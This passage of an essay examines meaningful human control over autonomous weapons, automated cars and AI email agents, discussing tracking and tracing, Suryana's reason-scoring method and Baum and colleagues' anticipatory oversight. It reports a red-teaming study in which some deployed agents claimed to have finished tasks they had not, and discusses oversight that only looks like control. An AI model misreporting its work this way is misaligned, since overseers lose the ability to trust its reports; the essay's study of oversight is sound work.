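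Only some of the people involved need to meet the conditions of control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts tracking and tracing to scientific research, also interprets the account this way. But the same person must satisfy both parts of the tracing condition at once.

Suppose that programmers have built a weapon and know its limits very well. They feel no responsibility for how anyone uses it, because they assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept this role, but they have had too little training and overrate the weapon. The organisation as a whole has all the required understanding, but nobody is likely to prevent a disaster, because the programmers don't think the danger is theirs to deal with and the commanders don't see it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility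 gap, even though nobody meant any harm.

The gap may be narrower than they suggest. The condition requires only that someone be in a position to understand. If the commanders could have taken a course on the weapon and didn't bother, they can be blamed for that, like the pilot who skipped her check. The gap is real if no such course existed, or if the commanders had no reason to suspect they needed one.

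Carmakers and drivers can divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way. A manufacturer knows the limits of its driving software and of human attention, but requires customers to accept all responsibility in its terms and conditions. The driver agrees, but overestimates both the car's abilities and her own ability to take over in time.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not merely to identify someone to blame afterwards. How much that person must understand about the inside of the machine is also disputed.

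### Why nobody has to decide at the last moment

On this account, campaigners against autonomous weapons are partly right. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Asaro and Sharkey that robots of the time could not reliably tell civilians who appear to be taking part in armed resistance from other civilians. If such a robot could start attacks by itself in an unpredictable place, it would not be under meaningful human control.

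They part company with Asaro over his demand that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda, who has written on NATO's procedures for choosing targets, suggested that a commander who follows these procedures keeps enough control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control an event from far away and long before it occurs. What they doubt is that existing procedures satisfy the tracing condition. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge:

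- how far and how accurately it shoots;
- whether it can comply with the law on this particular battlefield;
- whether her staff can switch it off immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over.

A rule requiring her to judge all this does not make her able to do it. She may also feel less responsible as she leaves more to computers, despite the rule.

### Proximal and distal reasons

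Tracking a person's reasons is complicated because she usually has several for the same act. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, give the example of a car that steers to the right. The driver may want this for several reasons at once: to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early, and to do well at work the next day.

They arrange such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the act, like the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more general and further from the act. They include plans, such as getting home, and, further still, values and laws. Distal reasons shape behaviour through proximal ones. A reason is proximal or distal only relative to other reasons, so a technician's command to a vehicle on Mars to steer left is proximal even though it takes minutes to arrive.

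A system can track proximal reasons well and distal ones badly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that slows, merges and gives way to pedestrians as it should, but does not follow the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. It might take an icy, unlit road to save four minutes, even if it performs each manoeuvre correctly.

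Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the distinction to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The company's defence was that he should have been watching. The car was responsive to his proximal intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to reach his destination alive, and the car could not respond to that intention because it neither detected the lorry nor could tell that he wasn't going to intervene. A different design could have slowed the car and parked it in the emergency lane after he had ignored several warnings.

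Mecacci and Santoni de Sio infer that more human intervention does not always mean more human control. A car with better automation might have tracked this driver's reasons better than one that left the hard part to him. People who want a human to decide on each serious act would recommend nearly the opposite.

Baum and colleagues find the same pattern in an AI agent that handles a professor's correspondence. The agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice and their requests clash with earlier commitments to journalists and collaborators. The professor cares a great deal about supervising her students and would be dismayed by this. She could have approved every refusal herself and still missed the problem, because it isn't visible in any single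 letter.

### Control in the service of bad ends

A system under meaningful human control can do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for military advantage. They say the weapon satisfies both conditions because it responds to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to, and she understands what it does and knows she will have to answer for it. The attack is a deliberate crime for which she is clearly culpable.

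In their view, meaningful human control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. It still matters in this case because it leaves someone whom others can rightly blame.

However, the example fits awkwardly with their definition. They said that a system must respond to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, but the weapon does not respond to the strongest one, that the attack would be wrong. It meets the definition only if "reasons" means whatever motivates the commander.

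### Veluwenkamp on which reasons a system should track

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, identifies this ambiguity. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on, which he treats as a mental state. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason, but she has no normative reason to take one if it isn't going to rain.

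Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory does. An addict readily acts on her motivating reasons, because she craves the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. But she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop, so she lacks control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote mostly of intentions, plans and values, and someone can have an intention that she has every reason to give up. Veluwenkamp keeps their scale but would place proximal and distal normative reasons on it instead.

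This part of his argument is convincing. A system that tracked only what its user intends would be a little like the classifier that tracked snow. It would usually do the right thing, but it would go wrong exactly when her intentions differed from her reasons.

The second part of his argument concerns responsibility:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
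2. Tracking plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role.
4. So the account is incompatible with the view that all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

A reason is agent-neutral if it applies to anyone in the same circumstances, and agent-relative if it depends on who a person is. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because it would produce some happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and I would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Classical utilitarianism holds that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On that view, the reason to avoid hitting a cyclist applies equally to the car's designer, its operator and everyone else, so the car's response to that reason does not show which of them is responsible if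 something goes wrong.

The argument shows that people who use tracking to assign responsibility have to assume that some reasons are agent-relative, but it doesn't show that any are. Veluwenkamp gives them three options. They can reject the view that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would exclude utilitarians and many others. They can go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they can no longer appeal to Fischer and Ravizza for support. Or, as he prefers, they can give up premise 2 and let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

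Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons an AI agent should track come from its user's roles. The professor has a reason to make time for her students because she supervises them. Her duty of confidentiality may ultimately rest on reasons that everyone shares, but it is still hers because it enters the agent's instructions through her job. They accept that their reply limits the account to cases where someone holds such a role.

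The reply works well for the professor but less well for a robotaxi, whose passenger, operator and regulator all have the same reason not to want a cyclist hurt, despite their different roles. Even in the professor's case, it is her role that identifies her as responsible, and one could establish that by tracing, without considering what the agent tracks.

Veluwenkamp's own option therefore seems the best reply, and it changes the account little. The tracing condition already requires a person who can see that others may hold her to account, so tracking need only make harm less likely. The option also helps with the unlawful attack. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the commander's weapon fails the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were wrong to say that it was under meaningful human control. The commander is still responsible, because the attack traces back to her. This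 may sound strange, since she does not control the weapon in the full sense, but the drunk driver is also responsible for what he does not fully control.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood objects that people control many things that track no moral reasons. Suppose that a colleague with a medical condition is coming to his office and may fall ill if the room is too cold. Wood now has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but his thermostat cannot detect it. The cleverer model does worse, because it cools the room to keep Wood comfortable in his thick sweater. He insists that the thermostat is still under his control, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning, and that if the colleague falls ill, it is because Wood forgot about him.

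He adds that international law does not require a weapon to track reasons or adapt to new moral information. In his view, weapons execute processes that people have set and make no decisions themselves.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had supplied much of an answer before Wood wrote. They apply the tracking condition to "systems-at-large", which include people, rules and surroundings as well as devices. In this case the system is the thermostat and Wood. If he remembers his colleague, he turns the dial, so the room's temperature depends on his moral reasons. Forgetting once doesn't show that the whole system is unresponsive. Fischer and Ravizza never required a mechanism to react to every good reason, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require responsiveness only on a sufficient number of occasions. The same answer applies to weapons. Even if the law doesn't require a missile to respond to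 new information, it requires commanders, who are part of the system, to take precautions.

This answer weakens the tracking condition, because almost any tool satisfies it if a competent user always counts as part of the system. The condition excludes more when nobody can intervene. Suppose that Wood sets the thermostat at seven in the morning and learns at noon that his colleague is coming. Neither he nor the device can now adjust the temperature, so the system does not track this reason. A defender of tracking should say that Wood has lost some control, though the loss hardly matters in an ordinary office. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio already treat tracking as a matter of degree. Wood would say that he has lost no control. The same disagreement arises over a weapon that nobody can recall, where more depends on who is right.

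In another of Wood's examples, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air does not control where the bullets land, but clearly controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence. Wood thinks that anyone who denies this would also have to say that a marksman loses control whenever the wind blows. That does not follow if control comes in degrees, since a breeze moves the marksman's bullet only slightly and he can allow for it. One can say that the man firing into the air controls the gun but not where its bullets land, and that he is responsible for both because he knew what might happen when he pulled the trigger.

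### Whose reasons count when they conflict

The tracking condition requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. A car may be under meaningful human control while it overrides its driver, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that an automated car should always obey the traffic laws and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but need not follow a driver's peculiar interpretation of either.

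For conflicts, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a scheme with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

Two stories illustrate this view. Lucy distrusts automation and drives home manually through thick fog. Her car lets her drive until it detects a wreck in her lane, then swerves around it. She meant to keep going straight, but her plan to get home safely takes priority. John, on the same road, has left the driving to his car. He sees the wreck and wants to drive on, although he knows he ought to help. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the car disconnects the steering and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer assistance. His legal duty to help takes priority because it is more distal than his plan to get home.

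The scheme is simple enough for engineers to use, but it treats more distal reasons as if they were morally more important. If John had been taking a woman in labour to hospital, the duty to stop would still be the more distal reason, and the car would still pull over. If a law were unjust, the scheme would make every car enforce it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other rules could give more weight to the driver's freedom, and that they are not necessarily campaigning for cars like John's. They regard the choice of which reasons a system should track as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

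Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that two people can accept their whole account, agree on every fact about John's car and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control. In their defence, nobody should expect a theory of control to settle what the law ought to be. People disagree about speed limits too, and a legislature decides. But a manufacturer who claims that its car is under meaningful human control tells the public little unless it also says whose reasons the car tracks and which reasons prevail when they conflict.

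A single person's reasons can also conflict. Baum and colleagues imagine a professor whose student urgently needs her time on the day her funder expects a report. Both duties come from her roles, and neither is clearly more distal, so her agent can't use the two rules to choose between them. They suggest that she set priorities for such cases before the agent starts, and revise them when she sees from its record that they were wrong. She won't foresee every conflict, so she also has to tell the agent when to stop and ask her.

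## Building and measuring tracking and tracing

To build a car that responds to the relevant human moral reasons, an engineer has to decide which reasons those are, how the car will detect them and how much responsiveness is enough. Several researchers, most of them at Delft, have tried to turn tracking and tracing into requirements that people can implement and check. They have to choose the reasons themselves, so a system can score well even if it doesn't respond to reasons they left out.

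### Four properties to design for

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system of people and software should have. One of its examples is hiring software. Applicants record answers to set questions, and the software scores their suitability from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. It learned to do this from current employees' interviews and annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores.

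The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system can work, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system ought to work. The hiring software may be able to score an applicant whose speech impairment affects her tone of voice, but its designers may decide that it shouldn't. They then have to build in a way to enforce this limit, such as a rule that sends her to a human interviewer.

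Second, people and software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The employer may use "teamwork" to mean a willingness to help colleagues, while the software has learned which facial expressions correlate with good evaluations. The classifier that detected snow instead of wolves had a similar mismatch.

The third property is that nobody should be responsible for more than she has authority over, or have authority over more than she is able to control. A manager who may reject any of the software's recommendations has authority, but she lacks the ability to use it if she signs the list without assessing anyone or sees the scores only after the selection is over.

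Finally, there should be explicit links between what the software does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The employer should know when she sets the pass mark that she will have to answer for whom it excludes. If a rejected applicant complains, an investigator should be able to find out who set the pass mark and who chose the training interviews.

This last property goes beyond the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. The original condition needs one person who is in a position to understand, whereas they expect moral understanding from everyone who makes morally significant decisions about the system's design, deployment or use. Even if records show who set the pass mark, they can't show that she understood what it would do.

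They regard the four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and each as a matter of degree. Deciding how much of each is enough requires studying the particular case closely, so an employer cannot just use the properties as a checklist.

### Who can change the system

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looks for principles that apply to any autonomous system. He draws nine of them from work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. Two are tracking and tracing themselves. The other seven tell engineers to:

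- distinguish people close to the system's operation from those further away;
- treat the technology, its users and the surrounding institutions as one system;
- apply meaningful human control both when designing a system and when evaluating it;
- keep improving the technology and its users after deployment;
- involve a broad range of affected people;
- make clear how the user and the machine share the work;
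- build in redundancy, so that one failure does not become a catastrophe.

He then maps who can influence a system. The user and the technology are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are designers, trainers and the people and things that share the environment, and further out are regulators and society. Those at the centre improve through experience, while those further out send software updates, provide training or change the rules. Waymo's software fix for passing school buses was one such update, but more violations followed, so being able to correct a system does not guarantee that the corrections work. Redundancy can also fall short, as it did in San Francisco, where all the cars needed their backup, the remote staff, at once.

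The map suits tracing better than tracking, because one can follow a line from the regulator to the designer to the car and ask what each person knows and can do. Calvert also describes an earlier model, built with colleagues, that scores how much meaningful control each person connected with an automated car can exert. He concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system.

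### Which reasons a car should consider

Suryana (2026) takes on that task in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation that Calvert co-supervised. He focuses on ordinary driving rather than on cars that must choose whom to kill. A car that follows a cyclist for miles on a narrow road may be technically safe, but it makes people uncomfortable and seems unreasonable.

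Suryana interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. He asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and why. Then he gave them a case in which a car has to decide whether to overtake a cyclist.

The experts gave 13 kinds of reason, including safety, compliance with rules, fairness, comfort, efficiency and environmental impact. One expert wanted cars to be polite, while another worried that overcautious cars would disrupt traffic. The last four interviews added no new kinds, which suggests that the list is fairly complete for experts like these.

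Suryana derives an order of priority from the cyclist case. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first. The safety of traffic as a whole and the traffic rules are important but conditional, and comfort and efficiency count only when they don't compromise safety. A car may therefore depart from a rule if following it strictly would put the cyclist at greater risk.

The researchers also sorted the experts' reasons into four levels, from moral norms through strategic and tactical reasons to operational ones such as braking now. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

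| Level | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Moral | 0.77 for one pair of coders |
| Tactical | 0.62 for one pair of coders |
| Strategic | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Operational | 0.00 to 0.18 |

The researchers settled every disagreement by discussion, but the low figures mean that at first they could barely agree on which reasons were strategic, even though they were trained and worked from the same list. This is a problem for anyone who wants a car to rank reasons by level. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scheme gives priority to the more distal reason, so an engineer using it would have to know which reason that was.

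Suryana follows Veluwenkamp in looking for normative reasons rather than motivating ones, but the interviews may not have found them. His coding scheme describes the levels as motivations or intentions, and an interview can reveal only what an expert believes the reasons to be. The experts may well be right, and some of them probably cycle themselves. But Suryana did not interview anyone as a cyclist, and he presents the results as Western views.

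### Scoring a path past a cyclist

Suryana adds a supervisory layer to model predictive control, an existing method in which the car plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. The layer represents human reasons mathematically, checks the car's behaviour against them and adjusts the behaviour when it does not match them.

He also uses reasons to choose between the paths a car could take. The method evaluates each path on each reason, combines the results across reasons and people, applies a "balance function" across the people, and computes a final score.

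The formula below is a simplified illustration of such a score, not the one in the dissertation, and its numbers are invented:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ − b(highest s − lowest s)

Each s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the path serves one person's reasons. Each w is the weight of that person's reasons, and the weights add up to 1. The number b sets the penalty for a path that serves one person well and another badly.

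Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a narrow road and may not legally cross the solid centre line. The cyclist's reasons have a weight of 0.5, the passenger's and the lawmaker's have a weight of 0.25 each, and b is 0.4.

| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Lawmaker | Weighted sum | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.105 |
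| Cross the line and pass wide | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

For staying behind, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.65. The penalty is 0.4 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.24, which leaves 0.41.

The penalty makes the car stay behind instead of crossing the line. The designer has changed only one number, while the road and everyone's reasons are the same. She could get the same result without a penalty by moving 0.1 of the weight from the cyclist to the lawmaker, which gives 0.69 for staying behind and 0.62 for crossing.

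This approach improves on a neural network that nobody can read, because people can see why the car stayed behind and can object to the weights.

However, a weighted sum does not enforce the experts' order of priority, because enough benefit to other people can outweigh danger to the cyclist. With weights of 0.1 for the cyclist, 0.5 for the passenger and 0.4 for the lawmaker, and no penalty, the car squeezes past the cyclist with a score of 0.70. To follow the experts, a designer would first rule out every path that endangers the cyclist and then score the rest.

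A high score shows only that a path agrees with the reasons in the formula, but tracking requires that the car would choose differently if the reasons were different. A car that always stayed behind cyclists would score well whenever staying behind was best, even though it would not be responding to the reasons. A test for tracking therefore has to vary the reasons, for example with scenarios in which the cyclist pulls over and waves the car past, or the passenger falls seriously ill.

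A car that used this formula would pass some of these tests. If the cyclist pulled over, the scores would change and so might the path. But if the passenger's score measured only punctuality, the car would treat a passenger having a heart attack like one commuting to work. So the car tracks only the reasons its designer put into the formula, weighted as she chose. Whether that counts as meaningful human control depends on whether she chose the relevant reasons, which can't be determined from the score.

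Suryana adds that tracking must cover all of the car's decision-making, including perception and prediction. A formula that gives cyclists great weight is no use if the car hasn't detected the cyclist.

### What drivers report and what cars record

To find out whether real systems meet the two conditions, Suryana studied drivers who use Tesla's partially automated driving, which they have to supervise. In one study he searched drivers' statements for words about safety and trust, and compared those passages with what tracking requires. In another he used drivers' accounts to assess both tracking and tracing.

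He reports that drivers' sense of safety and their trust are systematically related to the two conditions. Their experience of responsibility and their readiness to intervene changed as they drove. He limited the empirical work to one reason, safety, because he could not feasibly evaluate all of them at once, so a car could do well in these studies and still be unfair to pedestrians or waste fuel.

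Drivers' reports are good evidence of how a car seems to them but weaker evidence of what it tracks, because drivers can report only what they notice. The man who died in the 2016 Tesla crash may well have felt safe until the end, although his car could not respond to his intention to arrive alive. A driver may also distrust a car for braking when it has detected a hazard she hasn't seen.

Suryana therefore ran a driving-simulator experiment in which participants drove in several modes that divided control differently between them and the automation. He compared their answers to questions about meaningful human control with behavioural measures calculated from the simulator's records. The records captured some aspects of tracking in particular interactions but could not show tracing.

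Suppose the automation steers towards a parked van and the driver turns the wheel the other way. The record shows that what she wanted conflicted with what the car was doing, and exactly when. But this is evidence only of her intention at that moment. She may have misjudged the gap, in which case the car was responding to the better reason.

Tracing depends on what people understand. Two drivers may brake at the same moment and with the same force, one because she knows that the system overlooks stationary vehicles and that she would have to answer for a crash, and the other because she is startled. The car would record the same data for both. The person who satisfies the tracing condition may instead be an engineer who has never been in the car, so the car has no record of her.

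Interviewing the driver and the engineer would help, but their answers would not be an independent standard for measuring control. Suryana does not claim to have a true measure of control to check the answers or the records against. When the answers and the records agree, they support each other, but both could reflect how comfortable the drive was.

One of the propositions he defended with the dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Another is that an operator will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if she constantly sees the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, carmakers face a trade-off, because whatever makes the driver feel safe also makes her feel less responsible. The tracing condition doesn't strictly require her to feel responsible, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted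 tracing to motivate people to prevent accidents, and a driver who doesn't feel responsible has less motivation to do so.

### Giving an AI agent its terms beforehand

An AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour poses the problem in a different form. If the professor in Baum and colleagues' example approved each reply, she would save little time. If she reviewed only general patterns after the fact, her students might already have lost their meetings. Baum and colleagues therefore propose adding "anticipatory oversight", in which she sets out the agent's terms before it starts, inspects what it did and revises the terms. Their name for the terms is a "normative agenda", and it has four kinds of content:

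- the purposes of the delegation, such as dealing with routine correspondence;
- limits on what the agent may do, for instance with unpublished manuscripts;
- considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as her commitment to her students;
- conditions for handing a decision back to her, such as an unfamiliar kind of request.

The professor doesn't have to think of everything at the start. Suppose the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to six correspondents. Each had asked for it, and each time there was a sensible reason to agree. The professor realises she wanted stricter confidentiality only when she sees the six messages together, and she changes the agenda.

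The agenda should also allow for exceptions. The agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues think a closed list of rules could never cover all such cases. They want the system to preserve the reasons behind a rule, so that a further fact can override the rule.

The scheme can fail at four points:

1. **Specification.** The professor leaves out something that her role requires, such as time for her students.
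2. **Translation.** The system cannot put her agenda into a form that the agent can follow.
3. **Compliance.** The agent has the agenda in usable form but does not act on it.
4. **Inspection.** Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda, or the records make the comparison impossible.

The professor is at fault for a careless agenda or a skipped inspection. The company that provides the system is accountable for failures of translation and compliance, and for unusable records.

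Compliance failures already occur. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which Shapira and others attacked deployed agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. An inspection that relies on the agent's own reports would miss this failure, so the professor also needs records that the agent does not write. Baum and colleagues doubt that present systems meet their requirements. They say that if a high-risk use requires anticipatory oversight and nobody can yet provide it, people should postpone that use.

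### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose the professor has written a sensible agenda and checked the results carefully, but the agent exposes a collaborator's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes the collaborator an answer. They call this "strict moral answerability", a notion that one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. Like strict liability in law, it doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

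Someone who is answerable in this sense owes an explanation but doesn't necessarily deserve blame. The professor might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that something went wrong but showing that she couldn't reasonably have prevented it. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that a person is answerable for something only if she had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. The professor had no such opportunity because she couldn't foresee this particular leak. Kiener replies that she had one earlier, when she could take precautions against leaks in general, since taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against the harm.

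The reply is plausible because strict answerability requires only an explanation. A restaurant owner whose supplier deceived her still owes her poisoned customers an explanation, and few people would think that unfair. For the same reason, strict answerability fills only part of the responsibility gap. Sparrow wanted someone who could justly be blamed for a death in war, and an officer who owes the family an explanation may not deserve blame. Baum and colleagues claim to close the gap only for accountability, and they leave open who must pay compensation.

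### Whether the scheme only looks like control

Baum and colleagues worry that their scheme could create an illusion of control, because its agendas, inspection records and revisions would impress a regulator even if nobody was steering the agent. They answer that three features make such an illusion identifiable, though none of them prevents it. The agenda has to express reasons rather than a flat list of rules, inspection has to cover patterns over time, and the professor remains answerable whether or not she completed the required steps.

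If she downloads a template agenda and clicks "reviewed" on a summary every Friday, the first feature won't expose her, because the template may be full of well-written reasons and exceptions. The second will, but only if someone else studies the pattern of refusals and asks why she did nothing about it. The third gives her a motive to take more care, but it isn't evidence of control, because she is answerable whether or not she controlled anything.

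Baum and colleagues' definition of tracking requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda does, which suggests a more direct test. The professor could feed the agent a set of invented messages, raise the priority of student meetings and run the same messages again. If the refusals don't change, she doesn't control them, however good her records are. Baum and colleagues suggest a related use of simulation, which is to try out draft agendas and find cases they would handle badly.

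Passing this test would show that the agent follows her agenda, which an agreement score does not show. But the agenda might still lack the right reasons. If she had never thought about her students, for example, the agent could track her agenda perfectly while refusing to see them.

For that, Baum and colleagues rely partly on the professor's own inspections and partly on objections from the people affected. They acknowledge that these people need recognised standing and the resources to object. A doctoral student who depends on the professor for a reference may notice that the agent keeps declining her requests and decide not to mention it.

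## The view that limits set in advance are control enough

The professor in Baum and colleagues' example can read her agent's records on Friday and give it new terms on Monday, but a commander can't do that with an anti-tank weapon that is already in the air and out of radio contact. Wood thinks the commander still controls the weapon through what she decided before launch. He relies on the idea that people can control a task without controlling each step of it, which philosophers had already applied to much less dangerous machines.

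### The control paradox

People often adopt a technology to gain control over a task, and then fear losing control to it. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) names this pattern. According to The Living Library, Di Nucci also finds it in politics, where voters hand power to representatives in the hope of better government and then feel powerless.

Di Nucci worked out much of his answer earlier with Santoni de Sio, who later helped develop the tracking and tracing account. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), they argue that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. They distinguish control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity. A good tennis player has stopped watching her racket, yet she has more control over the ball than a beginner who concentrates on every movement of his arm. A guard who watches the front door of a bank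 all night is controlling, but lacks control if thieves are getting in from underneath.

Their everyday example is a corridor where the lights switch themselves on and off. The staff no longer use a switch, but they arguably have more control over how much electricity they use because nobody can forget to turn the lights off. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio add the condition that people must keep overall control of the system they have delegated the task to. The staff have this if they chose the lights at a department meeting and could reverse the decision at another. If the university's administrators imposed the lights, the staff don't control them, even if the lights suit everyone.

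This distinction resolves part of the paradox, because someone who no longer performs each step may still control the outcome. But people who fear a new technology may be worried about overall control, and they may be right. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat the use of AI in public offices as delegation, and ask whether people can understand the decisions, challenge them and take the task back. In their survey experiment on taxes, welfare and policing, gains in efficiency increased people's trust but reduced the control they felt they had. Feeling less in control doesn't prove that people have less control, but a citizen who has no say over the software that assesses her taxes is in much the same position as the staff whose administrators chose the lights.

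Military drones are a harder case. In his post *Are drones out of control?*, Di Nucci attributes the widespread fear of them to a bias in favour of conscious, direct control. But he and Santoni de Sio had conceded that a political leader who approves autonomous drones without a shut-down button no longer controls them, though she may be responsible for what they do. Wood does not make this concession. Drones presumably differ from the lights because a drone may need to be stopped at once, while a badly lit corridor can wait until the next department meeting.

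### How limits are supposed to give control

Wood's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before launch, the deployer chooses the system's equipment, where and when it will operate, for how long, and what it may attack.
2. Each choice rules out some of the things the system could otherwise do.
3. If she is competent, she can reasonably foresee what is left.
4. What the system then does follows from her decision to deploy it within those limits.
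5. So she controls it, even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch.

Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. Other limits restrict where and when a weapon is used. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Whoever deploys it can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night, when farm machinery is idle but enemy tanks are still operating.

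She can also set the conditions for firing. She might require all the weapon's sensors to agree, but switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where a tank hardly shakes the earth. She can upload a list of markings that identify what the weapon must never strike.

Wood counts all of these as limits on what the system can do, but they are not equally dependable. The short range restricts the weapon no matter how badly its software works, while the list of markings protects nobody if the software fails to recognise them.

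Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control requires people only in the policy loop. Otherwise, he argues, armies would lack control over anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and even long-range artillery, since nobody can call back a shell.

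This is a good argument against requiring control until the moment of impact. It is a weaker argument that the limits on an autonomous weapon are sufficient, because a shell lands before much can change. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the distance and delay increase.

Wood is less clear about how much the deployer has to foresee. He says that launching a system isn't enough for control and that competence is key, which is why his argument needs its third step. But he also says that people control even potentially unpredictable systems, and that the unpredictability may instead break the legal rule that attacks must distinguish soldiers from civilians. If control requires foresight, no one controls a sufficiently unpredictable system. If it doesn't, anyone able to launch a system controls it. Wood would do better to keep the foresight requirement and give up the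 claim about unpredictable systems.

### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what a person has decided, and "will-offloading" if the person lets it decide for them.

Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14. She knows that her weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, so she sends it at night. Every vehicle it attacks is one it attacks because of her decision. If it hits a bulldozer after all, Wood compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that there may be civilians inside. Both took a risk with a weapon they controlled. (Whether the risk was justified is another matter.)

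Wood's main example of will-offloading is software that sifts through intelligence and recommends targets. An analyst who believes the software has processed far more information than she could will tend to approve whatever it recommends. The recommendation also reaches her before she has formed a view, so it influences everything she thinks afterwards. Wood thinks nobody meaningfully controls the strikes, even though a person approves each one.

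On Wood's account, then, a weapon that nobody can stop may be under better control than software that cannot act without a person's approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, rank the two in the opposite order on their five-level scale.

The soldier could ask planning software where to send the anti-tank weapon. If it suggests square D-14 between two and three in the morning and she agrees after a glance at the map, the weapon will keep to limits that are formally hers. It carries out her decision if she checked for farms and would have refused a square that contained one. But if she would have agreed to any square on the map, she has offloaded the decision, and no person made the plan that the weapon carries out.

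So the two labels describe ways of using a system better than they describe systems. Wood partly accepts this, since he says that training and design can make recommendation software either help an analyst's judgement or replace it. But he also claims a difference in kind, because someone who deploys an autonomous weapon must consider the whole context in advance. She ought to, but the weapon will launch even if she hasn't.

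### Whether military procedure can supply the control

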